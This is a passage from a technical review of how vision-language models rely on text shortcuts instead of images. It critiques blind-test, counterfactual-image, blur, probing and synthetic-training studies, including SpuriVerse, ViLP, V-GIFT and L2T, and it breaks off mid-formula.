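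On the original questions, the models scored 40% to 69% with the images and 5% to 9% without them, a loss of 34 to 61 points. On the questions written by Gemini, the average loss was only 16 to 45 points, because the models did worse on them with the images. Without the images, they scored 1% to 10%. Gemini's questions were therefore no easier to answer from the text than the originals, at least for models that had not trained on them. The driving experiment by Kulgod and colleagues showed that data can contain cues that a model learns quickly, even if the model's blind score is low before training.

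The low scores on the original questions are hard to reconcile with the high scores that Yuan and colleagues found, since both studies used AI2D. The studies used different mixes of benchmarks, and the six open models were small and may have known less. But a score of 5% to 9% is also well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the models must often have declined to answer or had no options to choose from. Singla and colleagues conclude that very few of their questions can be answered from text, but some might become answerable if the models had to pick from a list.

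Machine-made test questions can also have wrong reference answers. In their study, human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the reference answers that Gemini wrote when it had only the image, compared with 12% to 22% for the other three kinds. Without those corrections, a model that read the image correctly would often have lost marks for disagreeing with Gemini.

### What a blind score bounds

The vision-blind gap is the share of questions a model answers correctly with the image minus the share it answers correctly without it. This gap is a lower bound on the share the model answers correctly only when it has the image. The gap is 47.0% of the questions for GPT-6 Astra on the tasks by Guo and colleagues, and 28.1% for GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro.

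A model can get at most B of the total questions right both with and without the image. For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, at most 47.9 of its 76.0 points could come from questions it also answers correctly without the image. That is the most of the score that the text could explain, and the model may still have used the image for many of those questions.

The ceiling applies only to the model and prompt in the test. If a model declines to answer when the image is missing, B will be too low, and the test may miss text cues that the model uses when it has an image. The ceiling also treats every question as depending either on the image or on the text. If the wording rules out two of four options and the image decides between the other two, the question may count as depending only on the image.

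Researchers also cannot tell from a blind score alone where a shortcut came from, because general knowledge, dataset patterns and leaked test questions can all raise the score. A model that learned many shortcuts from synthetic data can still get a low blind score if the test's text contains none of the same patterns. Release dates can rule out some explanations, as they did for the text-only X-ray model. To trace a shortcut to a particular dataset, researchers have to compare versions of a model trained with and without it, which outsiders cannot do for GPT-5.1 or Gemini-3-Pro.

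## Tests with the image present: spurious features, unusual pictures and masked regions

Researchers can study how a model uses a picture, which blind tests cannot show, by leaving the picture in place and changing what it shows. For example, they might add a misleading object or blur the part the question is about. If the model relies on a shortcut, its answer should follow the shortcut instead of the picture. These tests bear on the third claim against synthetic data, that models use shortcuts even when the image is available. Like the blind tests, they provide little evidence about where the shortcuts came from, because nearly all of them examine finished models.

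### Questions with misleading features

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects questions that GPT-4o got wrong because something in the picture pointed to the wrong answer. For example, a model might say the weather is rainy when the picture shows a person holding an umbrella in bright sunshine. The umbrella is a spurious feature, like the grass around a cow, and a blind test would miss its effect because the model isn't given the image.

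The SpuriVerse benchmark began with 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks. GPT-4o answered 11,225 of them incorrectly. It then reviewed its own errors and proposed spurious features that might have caused them, which left 1,717 candidates. Two members of the research team checked these and kept 194.

To confirm that the features affected models' answers, Yang and colleagues generated counterfactual pictures. GPT-4o wrote two scene descriptions for each question, both with the same right answer but only one with the spurious feature. An image generator made ten pictures from each description. For the umbrella question, this would give ten sunny scenes with umbrellas and ten without. A question stayed in the benchmark if at least one of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max) scored at least 30 points lower on the pictures with the feature than on those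 without it. This left 124 questions, each with its own type of spurious correlation.

Because the question and the right answer stay the same, a large difference in accuracy between the two groups is good evidence that the feature affects the model. But with only ten pictures per group, a model that got half of them right regardless of the feature would still show a drop of 30 points or more 13% of the time. With three such models, at least one would show such a drop 35% of the time if their results were independent. The true false positive rate is probably lower, since a model will often get nearly all or nearly none of ten similar pictures right.

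The 124 questions are also only about 1% of GPT-4o's errors. The filters were strict, so this figure doesn't estimate the share of errors caused by spurious features, but the study gives no reason to think they cause most errors.

In 37% of the questions, the model focused on the most prominent thing in the scene, such as someone jumping in the centre when the question was about a person sitting in the corner. In another 33%, it inferred too much from an object, for instance that a person walking with ski poles was skiing. Some of the remaining mistakes, such as taking a mannequin for a real person, could be ordinary recognition errors.

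Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the original photographs, on the generated pictures with the spurious feature, and on ordinary questions from the same four benchmarks. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Original photographs | Generated pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
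| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models scored below chance on the original photographs. Two open models tied for the highest score, 37.9%, and the best closed model reached 37.1%. GPT-4o scored very low because the benchmark contains only questions it had already got wrong. Other models tend to make similar mistakes, so the selection probably lowered their scores too. The generated pictures are a fairer test, though the 30-point filter also favoured questions on which at least one model did badly.

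Yang and colleagues attribute the gap between the misleading and the ordinary questions to the spurious features, but the two sets contain different questions, and the ordinary ones may be easier. Generated pictures without the feature would have been a better control, but the 15-model comparison leaves them out. Its newest models date from the first half of 2025, so the scores don't measure how often current models make these mistakes.

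Yang and colleagues warned three models in the prompt that the picture might contain spurious features, and asked them to describe any such features and then answer without relying on them. Scores on the generated pictures rose by 15 to 23 points, to between 52% and 58%, while scores on ordinary questions changed by no more than 2 points. The models could therefore extract more information from these pictures than they did by default. This supports the third claim, at least for shortcuts within the image.

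MM-SpuBench (2024), an earlier benchmark, has questions about the features themselves. Each question shows a picture of an object and lists four features, three of them spurious, and the model has to choose the one that is best for identifying the object. As Yang and colleagues point out, a model could choose a spurious feature and still have recognised the object by the right one. SpuriVerse avoids this problem because its questions are about the scene itself.

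### Looking more closely or distrusting the obvious answer

Yang and colleagues then tuned two open models on part of SpuriVerse and tested them on types of spurious correlation absent from the tuning data. The table shows scores on the original misleading photographs and on ordinary questions, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Tuning data | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, misleading | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary | Llama-3.2-11B, misleading | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary |
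|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Misleading photographs | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated misleading pictures | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Tuning on the generated pictures raised Qwen's score on unfamiliar misleading photographs from 35.2% to 78.4%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general ability to avoid shortcuts and attend to the whole scene. Tuning on ordinary questions had little effect, so practice with the format does not explain the gain.

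But the models may have learned to reject the obvious answer instead of looking more closely at the image. In SpuriVerse, the answer that the spurious feature suggests is always wrong. The guessing score of 40.7% is consistent with a set of 78 two-option questions and 46 four-option ones. A model that ruled out the suggested answer and guessed among the rest would get all of the two-option questions and a third of the four-option ones right, scoring 75%. The tuned models scored only slightly higher than that.

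The drop of 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions is consistent with this explanation, since the obvious answer to an ordinary question is usually right. Yang and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the models had been relying on shortcuts to answer ordinary questions. The models cannot have rejected the obvious answer every time, or they would have scored far below 57% on the ordinary questions. They may have learned to reject it only when the picture contained something conspicuous.

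Qwen showed the clearest sign of closer attention to the image. After tuning on the misleading photographs, it scored 10 points higher on other misleading photographs and no lower on ordinary questions. But each test set had only about 25 misleading photographs, so the gain amounts to two or three questions.

A decisive test would use pictures in which the spurious feature is present and the obvious answer is right, such as a person holding an umbrella in the rain. A model that had learned to use the whole picture would answer "rainy", unlike one that had learned to reject the answer an umbrella suggests. The generated pictures without the feature would also help, because a model that rejects the obvious answer would score lower on them. Yang and colleagues report neither test for the tuned models.

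### Pictures that contradict common knowledge

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViLP, a benchmark of 300 questions, each with three pictures that require different answers. One picture fits the answer that the text suggests, and the other two contradict it. For example, a question about the tall animal with the longest neck suggests a giraffe, but the picture may show a long-necked elephant or camel. The model has to name the animal in one word without a list of options, so knowing that "giraffe" is wrong is not enough.

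Such pictures rarely exist, so Luo and colleagues made them with image generators, sometimes producing hundreds of candidates to get one that matched the question. They also preceded each question with a statement that points to the expected answer.

| | Two unusual pictures | Expected picture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 67.3% | 76.7% |
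| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 91.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 29.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o without pictures | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GPT-4o got 66.2% of the unusual answers right with the pictures and none without them, so it used the picture for at least that share of the questions, even though the text suggested a different answer. Its errors may have come from following the text or from misidentifying something in a strange generated picture, and the score does not separate the two.

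Some errors come from the format of the answer rather than from misreading the picture. Cambrian-1-8B scored 8.7% on the unusual pictures, mostly because it did not give one-word answers in 62% of cases. Luo and colleagues read those answers and judged 59% of them correct in context, which would raise the score to about 48%.

Luo and colleagues expected the opening statement to mislead the models. It lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's score from 41.5% to 35.3%, but raised GPT-4o's from 56.0% to 66.2%. They suggest that the statement made the question clearer. If so, some of GPT-4o's errors without the statement came from unclear questions rather than a preference for the expected answer.

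The shortcuts in ViLP are knowledge-based, so a low score is not evidence against synthetic instruction data. Instruction tuning could still affect how much a model relies on that knowledge, but testing this requires comparing models with different tuning data. All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier.

### Preference training with pairs of images

Luo and colleagues also developed a training method, Image-DPO, to make models rely more on the picture. Ordinary preference pairs let a model learn from the wording of the two answers. Image-DPO instead keeps the question and answer the same and pairs two images, one intact and one corrupted. The loss for each pair is

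L = −log σ( α·π(A|Q,I) / π₀(A|Q,I) − α·π(A|Q,I′) / π₀(A|Q,I′) )

Here π is the model's probability of answer A for question Q, and π₀ is the same probability from an earlier version of the model. I is the intact image, I′ is the corrupted one, and α sets the scale. (Standard DPO uses the logarithms of these ratios.) Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at 0.693. If α is 1 and training raises the answer's probability by 20% with the intact image and lowers it by 20% with the corrupted one, the loss falls to 0.513. The text is the same in both cases, so only the image can make the two probabilities change differently.

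The model being trained also helped make the data from existing photographs. It chose an image generator or editor, wrote the instructions for it, and then wrote questions and answers about the resulting images. Luo and colleagues corrupted each image by blurring it, pixelating it or editing its contents.

This design removes text shortcuts, but the model could still learn a visual one. It could give any answer a lower probability when the picture is blurred or pixelated, without checking whether the answer matches the picture. The edited images reduce this risk because image quality is less of a clue.

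Image-DPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on the unusual pictures from 29.7% to 34.2%. The model's score on the expected pictures also rose, from 71.3% to 75.0%, which suggests that it had not merely learned to reject the expected answer. The SpuriVerse experiment lacks this kind of control.

Ordinary preference training on the same kind of generated data raised the score on the unusual pictures to only 31.3%, and adding the corrupted images to that training gave 31%. Pairing the images therefore seems to account for about 3 of the 4.5 points. The full gain is still small, at 27 more correct answers out of 600. Scores on other benchmarks also improved slightly. On MM-Vet, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 31.1 to 32.3. Cambrian-8B gained 12 points on the unusual pictures, but better instruction-following could explain much of this, because the model had often failed to give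 one-word answers before the training.

### Blurring the region that matters

ViLP and SpuriVerse need specially made pictures, whereas *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* uses ordinary benchmark pictures and blurs the region that the question asks about. Its Visual Sensitivity Index measures how much the blur changes the model's probabilities, and a sample counts as insensitive when the index is below 0.05. Across six open models and three benchmarks, 40% to 97% of samples were insensitive, depending on the model and benchmark.

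A model with an index below 0.05 could still lower its probability of "yes" from 99% to 93%, or from 50% to 35%. According to the study, the 40% to 97% range is not an artefact of this cutoff, but the study's own figures show that the cutoff matters. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 41.5% of samples were below 0.05 and 24.5% were below 0.01. When the whole picture was blurred, only 6% were below 0.05, so this model nearly always responds to the loss of the whole picture.

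A model can also be right to keep its answer after a region is blurred. Half of the questions in POPE, one of the three benchmarks, are about an object that is not in the picture, so there is no relevant region to blur. The study's object detector still marked a region for more than 97% of the POPE questions, so for most absent objects it must have marked something else. If there is no spoon in the picture, blurring a fork should not change the answer "no". This could explain much of the insensitivity on POPE, where an average of 42% of samples were below the cutoff.

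Faulty output may have added to the count for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which repeated a meaningless token on 67% of the POPE questions. The study left these responses out of its accuracy figures but kept them in its sensitivity figures, and a model stuck on one token would probably repeat it whether or not the picture was blurred.

The study argues that the image encoders registered the blur even when the models' answers hardly changed. It trained a linear probe on the features from each model's encoder, using 83 pictures on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to the blur. The probes distinguished blurred from clear pictures 72% to 79% of the time, while the models' most likely next token changed for only 2% to 11% of the same pictures. The study calls the difference between these rates, about 70 percentage points, a gap between the encoder and the language model.

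That subtraction exaggerates the gap, because a probe that guessed would score 50%, while a model that ignored the blur would change 0% of its answers. A probe can also detect a blur that leaves enough information to answer the question. The probes were more accurate on sensitive pictures, at 86% to 91%, which suggests that the blur changed the insensitive pictures less.

If the models were ignoring relevant evidence, their insensitive answers should be wrong more often than their sensitive ones. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of samples wrong and none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, a test of visual details, it got 15% of the least sensitive fifth wrong and 25% of the most sensitive fifth. Most insensitive answers were correct on both benchmarks, which would be unlikely if the model had been guessing.

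Different models also tended to be insensitive to the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. The study concludes that insensitivity is a property of the sample. The correlation is consistent with its explanation that similar pretraining leads models to neglect the same pictures, but it would also appear if some blurred pictures still contained enough evidence for any model.

Better evidence of neglect comes from questions that depend closely on a diagram or chart. On the mathematics questions in MMStar, where the study blurred the whole picture, a randomly chosen wrong answer from Qwen2.5-VL-32B had a lower index than a randomly chosen right one 85% of the time. The figure for science questions was 87%. These results are based on only 34 mathematics questions and 46 science questions, and LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the reverse relationship on mathematics. The study therefore recommends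 using the index as one signal among several.

### Blurring the whole picture in steps

In their study of visual ignorance, Zhou and colleagues tested three small open models on twelve benchmarks, blurring each picture at seven increasing strengths. To exclude answers that stayed the same by luck, they counted a model's answer as unchanged only if it matched its answer for the unblurred picture at every strength. A model guessing "yes" or "no" at random would pass this test less than 1% of the time.

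At the strongest blur, where the outlines of objects were no longer visible, 32.2% of answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 28.7% from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48.1% from LLaVA-v1.6-7B had not changed at any blur level. One model, asked what some cows were eating, answered "hay" at every level, although the right answer was grains. As the blur increased, its explanation shifted from what was visible in the image to the general association between cows and hay.

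The step-by-step test rules out random agreement but not a consistent default answer. On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% at the strongest blur. About half of the answers stayed the same at every blur level, and 93.3% of those were right. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that benchmarks reward answers that do not respond to visual detail.

A model that uses pictures well could produce almost the same numbers. Suppose it answers "yes" when it sees the object and "no" otherwise. As the blur increases, its "yes" answers turn to "no" and its "no" answers stay the same. About half of its answers would then be unchanged, with about the same accuracy as before, while overall accuracy would fall to near 50%. Counting the unchanged "yes" and "no" answers separately would show how much of the result this behavior explains.

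Zhou and colleagues also removed the pictures completely. The three models then scored 34% to 38%, compared with 55% to 68% with the clear pictures, so the picture mattered for a large share of the questions.

### Looking for neglect in internal states

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs in a model's internal states that might show whether it used the picture, even when its answer does not. Asadi and colleagues had found that models often describe images they have not received, and Ben-Levi and colleagues wanted to know whether something similar happens when the image is present.

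They ran two open models on each question with and without its picture. If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response with the picture "mirage-like". If the response without the picture expressed uncertainty or a need for the picture, they labelled the response with the picture "non-mirage-like". They also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times, which sometimes changed the label. This gave them pairs of differently labelled responses to nearly the same question about the same picture.

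Linear probes on the models' main internal states distinguished the two labels 57% to 75% of the time in separate tests on three benchmarks, where guessing gives 50%. A simple classifier that used only the words of the responses reached 45% to 67%. The probes did better in every comparison, by 1 to 13 points, so the internal states contain some information that the wording does not.

The labels make this information hard to interpret. A model might answer "no" when asked about pneumonia without an X-ray, then use a healthy X-ray to reach the same answer in similar words. Ben-Levi and colleagues would label the second response mirage-like even though it was based on the image. Their probes may have learned to detect questions that a model will answer without an image.

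Another type of probe scored up to 98% using the difference between the model's internal states with and without the picture. But those states included ones from the written responses, and the labels depended on whether the model answered or expressed uncertainty without the picture. The probe therefore had almost direct access to what it was meant to predict.

Ben-Levi and colleagues also propose that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from the text alone, or it may form a false internal picture and answer from that. The distinction would matter for synthetic data, because removing text shortcuts from a dataset would address only the first cause. To support it, they measured how much a question by itself helps a model to find the right answer a*:

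PHI = log p(a*|Q) − log p(a*|Q₀)

Q is the question, and Q₀ is "What is the answer?". Ovis2.5-2B averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question multiplied the probability of the right answer by about 3.3 (as a geometric mean). On VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark, it averaged −0.41, so the question lowered the probability by about a third. The probes were also most accurate on VQA-RAD. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that mirages there mostly come from false internal pictures, since the text helps so little.

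A further experiment did not support the idea that a mixture of two causes made the other benchmarks harder for the probes. If it had, training only on questions that need the image should have raised accuracy, but accuracy stayed at around 60%. Ben-Levi and colleagues respond that people and models may need the image for different things. They describe their evidence as correlational and the two causes as a hypothesis.

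### Edits that change the right answer

The strongest evidence that a model neglects the image comes from edits that make the original answer wrong. A model that gives the same answer after a blur may be using details that are still visible, but these edits rule out that explanation. Zhou and colleagues used 197 pairs of pictures from VLMBias, a test of familiar objects with unfamiliar details. One pair asks how many legs an ostrich has, and shows it with two legs in the normal picture and three in the edited one.

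Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for both pictures. The result was similar when Zhou and colleagues reworded the question as an instruction to count. The unchanged answers are clear failures under the behavioural definition of understanding, because the relevant part of the picture had changed. The likely cause is again a knowledge-based shortcut, since a language model can give the usual number of legs on an ostrich without using the picture.

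The model may have failed to detect the third leg, or it may have detected it and answered "2" anyway. To find out which, Zhou and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of the language model to predict the count, from 1 to 9. In 49.8% of the examples where the model gave the familiar answer, a probe at some middle layer gave the correct count a probability above 50% before later layers favoured the familiar one. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figure was 62.5%.

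The right count therefore seems to have been available inside the model in about half of the failures. This is probably an overestimate, because a failure was included if even one of several layers favoured the right count, and the probes' readings varied a lot from layer to layer. Checking how often the probes gave some third, irrelevant count a probability above 50% would show how many of these cases could be due to chance.

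Zhou and colleagues also tested where the edit begins to affect the answer. They ran the 3-billion-parameter model on the normal picture but, at one layer, replaced its internal state at the last position of the prompt with the state from the edited picture. Replacing the state in the early or middle layers did little. Most of the effect appeared at layer 27 of 36, in the attention step, where the model gathers information from other positions, including those of the image.

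Even at the last layer, the replacement raised the score of the correct count relative to the familiar one by only 0.301 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 1.35. Replacement at this layer has the same effect as showing the model the edited picture, so 0.301 is the full average effect of the edit. The third leg influenced the model, but far too weakly to change most answers.

Training could strengthen that influence. Zhou and colleagues tuned the same model by reinforcement learning on normal and edited pictures with the same questions, and its accuracy on the examples they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. The training set included both kinds of picture, so the model could not have succeeded by always rejecting the familiar count. But the training pictures also came from VLMBias, so the model may have memorised particular edited animals. The training also required the model to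 describe the visual evidence before answering, which might have helped by itself. Zhou and colleagues used the tuned model to find which layers had changed, and did not compare it with models tuned on other data.

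## Synthetic data designed to require the image

Most of the shortcuts in the datasets described so far were accidental, arising from the rooms someone happened to scan or the way a model phrases a wrong answer. A developer who generates data can control these patterns. For example, photographs usually have their main subject near the middle, but a program can draw objects in every position equally often. *VisionFoundry* (2026) makes a similar case for synthetic images, suggesting that natural images may not systematically cover the variation that robust perception requires. Selecting existing examples, as Dong and colleagues did with VisNec, cannot add combinations that the dataset lacks.

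### One object on a black background

In *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of control on one simple task. A program draws a single object on a black background, and the question asks where it is ("Where is the red square?"). The answer options are the nine regions of a three-by-three grid, from "top left" to "bottom right", in random order.

The training objects were plus signs in six colours and four other shapes in white. The program made 1,620 images by drawing each object in two sizes at 81 positions, nine in each region. Rizzoli and colleagues trained on 1,296 of them and used the rest for validation. Every object appears equally often in every region, so neither the question nor the object's colour, shape or size gives a clue to the answer. A model that can't see the image can only guess, which gives 11% accuracy and a loss of ln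 9, or 2.20 nats. A model that uses the image can reduce this loss to zero.

They tuned five models on these images and tested them on 8,548 questions about photographs from COCO, such as "Where is the person?". For comparison, they tuned the same models on 161,086 COCO questions, and on 1,296 COCO questions balanced by object category and position. The table shows accuracy on the photographs, averaged over five runs for the tuned models.

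| Model | Untuned | Synthetic (1,296) | All COCO (161,086) | Balanced COCO (1,296) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30% | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45% | 65% | 26% | 64% |
| Molmo | 37% | 58% | 6% | 45% |
| Qwen2-VL | 39% | 60% | 20% | 61% |
| CLIP | 22% | 22% | 36% | 36% |

Synthetic training did far better than training on all of COCO for the four models that write answers, but the comparison is weak because the COCO runs failed. LLaVA-NeXT produced empty strings, and Molmo gave invalid answers that strung together "center", "left" and "right". A model that had only learned a shortcut would instead have given the most common position, which would probably score about 36%. CLIP got that score in the COCO runs with almost no variation, and 11% on the synthetic test, as a fixed answer would. Rizzoli and colleagues used the same training settings for all of COCO as for a set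 124 times smaller, and those settings may not have suited the larger set.

The balanced COCO set is a fairer comparison. The four models averaged 59% after training on it and 57% after synthetic training, so the drawings were about as useful as the same number of balanced photographs. Results varied widely by model, however. Synthetic training was 13 points better for Molmo and 24 points worse for LLaVA-NeXT. Training on drawings raised the score on photographs by 19 points on average, and training on photographs raised the score on drawings by about the same amount.

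Just 130 drawings produced most of the gain on photographs, so the models may already have had much of the necessary information and learned from the drawings to report it correctly. Before training, for instance, several models tended to place middle-row objects in the top or bottom row.

Rizzoli and colleagues did not test the models without images, but the gain on photographs is unlikely to come from a text shortcut in the training data, because the drawings contained no COCO objects and showed every position equally often.

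### Extra objects and internal probes

A picture with only one object allows a different shortcut, because the model can ignore the object's name and report where the only bright shape is. Rizzoli and colleagues made versions of the drawings with extra objects, which they call distractors (the word here doesn't mean wrong answer options). A white square might appear among other white shapes, or a red plus among pluses of other colours, so the model has to use the name to find the right one.

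LLaVA-NeXT seems to have partly learned the shortcut. After training on single objects, it scored 100% on single-object drawings but only 58% on drawings with five extra objects. LLaVA-OneVision fell from 100% to 89%, while Molmo lost 3 points and Qwen2-VL lost 7. Adding one extra object to the training images raised scores on the drawings with five extra objects to 77% for LLaVA-NeXT and 98% for LLaVA-OneVision.

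Extra objects helped less consistently with photographs:

| Extra objects in training | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-OneVision | Molmo | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| 1 | 42% | 66% | 60% | 59% |
| 3 | 54% | 60% | 60% | 58% |
| 5 | 48% | 60% | 65% | 54% |

The first row differs slightly from the earlier results because Rizzoli and colleagues report different scores for this comparison. They conclude that moderate clutter helps and too much can hurt. LLaVA-NeXT's results fit that conclusion, although its scores varied widely between runs. But Molmo did best with five extra objects, and LLaVA-OneVision did worse with three than with none.

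They also trained a linear probe on each layer of the language model to predict the object's position from the internal state at the end of the question. Tuning on the drawings made the probes more accurate on drawings for all four models, and on photographs for every model except LLaVA-NeXT. In those three models, training therefore improved the internal information about position as well as the answers. LLaVA-NeXT's probes became slightly less accurate on photographs even though its answers improved by 13 points, so some of its gain may come from better use of information it already had.

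### Mixing in tasks that text cannot solve

General instruction data covers too many skills to replace with drawings. *V-GIFT* keeps the ordinary data and adds a small number of examples whose answers depend on the picture. It uses three tasks:

- **Rotation:** A program turns a photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the model has to give the angle.
- **Colour matching:** The program turns a photograph grey, marks five points and lists their original colours in random order. The model has to match each point to its colour.
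- **Point matching:** The program marks a point on an object in one picture and three candidate points in another. The model has to choose the candidate that corresponds to the first point.

A model guessing without the image would get a quarter of the rotations right, a third of the point matches, and all five colours in one case out of 120. But a task can require the image without requiring the intended skill. For example, a grey photograph preserves brightness, so a model could match the darkest point to the darkest colour without recognising what is in the picture.

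The answers to the first two tasks come directly from the image or the edit. For point matching, the answer comes from DINOv2, an image network. Five people checked 50 of the point-matching examples, and the majority judged 41 meaningful.

The added examples amounted to 10% of the original data for two versions of LLaVA-1.5 and 3% for OneVision-1.5, a newer model. The table gives average scores on four visual benchmarks (CV-Bench's two-dimensional questions, POPE, MMStar and BLINK).

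| Model | Ordinary data | With added tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, Vicuna-7B language model | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-7B language model | 57.8 | 58.7 |
| OneVision-1.5-4B | 65.7 | 66.9 |

The gains are small but appear in all three models. Most of OneVision's gain came from BLINK, where its score rose from 48.8 to 52.5. Some BLINK questions also involve matching points, so practice on that task may have helped directly. However, training on rotation or colour matching alone also raised the BLINK score of the Qwen version of LLaVA-1.5. The reported gains may be slightly overstated, because the 3% and 10% shares were also the ones that gave the highest scores on these benchmarks.

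Longer training does not explain OneVision's gain, because another 3% of ordinary instruction data left its average at 65.6. The timing of the new tasks also mattered for the Qwen version of LLaVA-1.5. Putting them in a separate stage before instruction tuning gave an average of 57.7, about the same as leaving them out. Putting them afterwards lowered the average to 39.9, because the model forgot much of what it had learned.

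Unlike most such studies, *V-GIFT* includes measurements of how much the model relies on the image. Its TVI score, which is higher when a model relies less on language priors, rose by about 10% on CV-Bench but by only 0.3% on MMStar. On VLind-Bench, which tests whether models can overcome common-sense expectations and language priors, accuracy rose by 0.3 and 0.6 points on the two measures. *V-GIFT* reports no scores with the images withheld. One would expect small gains like those on MMStar and VLind-Bench if the model learned to look at the picture for the new tasks, such as rotation questions, but still used the wording to answer many other questions.

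### Predicting the question as well as the answer

L2T, a method by Zhou and colleagues, trains a model to predict the question as well as the answer. It adds no data and slows training by less than 1%.

The method depends on questions that contain information about the picture. *V-GIFT*'s rotation question has the same wording every time, so learning to predict it would teach the model nothing about the image. With a small model, training on the full questions improved scores on eight benchmarks by a relative 6% on average. The gain rose to 11% when training left out the markers for the user's and assistant's turns and stock phrases such as "Answer the question using a single word or phrase".

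About two thirds of that 11% came from RefCOCO, which tests how well a model describes part of a picture. The score there rose from 14.8 to 23.1. The training data includes questions that describe a region and ask for its coordinates. In ordinary tuning the model only reads these descriptions, but L2T also trains it to write them. Much of the gain on RefCOCO may therefore come from extra practice at the tested task. Zhou and colleagues similarly attribute the improvement in reading text in images to some training questions that list words from the picture.

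They also tried L2T on different kinds of instruction data, each mixed with 10% of other kinds. With GPT-generated data, the average relative gain over four benchmarks was 10%, but again most of it came from RefCOCO. The other three scores rose by 0.1 to 1.3 points. With data about locating objects, where the questions contained only fixed templates and coordinates, the average gain was close to zero.

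Zhou and colleagues measured reliance on the image by comparing the model's performance with the real image and with random noise. The 9% increase came from their smallest model, which has half a billion parameters. Part of the increase may come from worse performance with noise. On training questions from VQA v2, L2T slightly increased the loss with the real image. If measured reliance also rose there, the loss with noise must have risen more, which suggests that the model relied less on the text but not that it used the image better. On unfamiliar documents, the loss with the real image fell, which is better evidence of improved vision.

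L2T also made models slightly less likely to describe objects that were not in the image. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 48.6% to 46.2%.

### New examples from a model's mistakes

Ben Melech Stan and colleagues based their synthetic data on a model's mistakes. They collected training questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered incorrectly and GPT-4o answered correctly. GPT-4o then diagnosed each mistake and wrote new examples that called for similar reasoning. Some used the original photographs, and others used newly generated images. The final set had 553,992 examples, 58% with generated images.

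They added some of these examples to 624,610 ordinary ones and compared the result with adding the same number of real examples from each benchmark's training set instead. The additions were 0.9% to 1.6% of the size of the ordinary data.

| Benchmark | Nothing added | Real examples added | Synthetic examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 26.7 | 31.6 | 30.8 |
| ScienceQA | 70.7 | 70.0 | 71.8 |
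| OK-VQA (questions needing outside knowledge) | 57.0 | 54.3 | 61.3 |

The synthetic examples' large advantage on OK-VQA is less impressive than it looks, because the real examples probably repeated questions already in the model's training data. Zhou and colleagues list OK-VQA among the sources of LLaVA-665K, which supplied the ordinary data. On InfoVQA, real examples did slightly better than synthetic ones.

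When Ben Melech Stan and colleagues mixed the three kinds of synthetic data and raised the total to 124,922 examples, or 20% of the ordinary data, scores rose by an average of 4.3 points on these three benchmarks and 1.0 point on five others. Much of the benefit was therefore specific to the benchmarks whose questions had guided the new data. The mixture also did better than two other synthetic datasets of the same size on seven of the eight benchmarks.

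Starting from mistakes should favour skills that the model lacks, but it does not ensure that the new questions require the image. For the examples with generated images, GPT-4o wrote ten questions per mistake, and the image generator made ten pictures for each question. The same question could appear up to ten times with the same answer, so a model could memorise the answer without looking at the picture. The paired photographs in VQA v2 guard against this. The filter checked whether answers were correct, but not whether a model could find them from the text alone.

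Ben Melech Stan and colleagues reported only benchmark scores and did not measure reliance on the image. Han and colleagues raised several kinds of benchmark scores by adding a training phase without images, so higher scores alone do not show that a model uses the image more.

One of the largest gains may also have a simpler explanation. Accuracy on a two-way version of the Oxford-Pets dataset rose from 39.6% to 96.4% after training on examples about recognising objects. The original score was below the 50% expected from guessing, so the untuned model may have had trouble with the answer format or a systematic bias towards the wrong option.

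### Conditions for a dataset that requires the image

These designs suggest how to keep text shortcuts out of training data and how to check whether a model has learned any. Most important, the answers should be balanced given the text. The highest accuracy a blind model can reach is

A = Σₜ p(t) · maxᵧ p(y | t)

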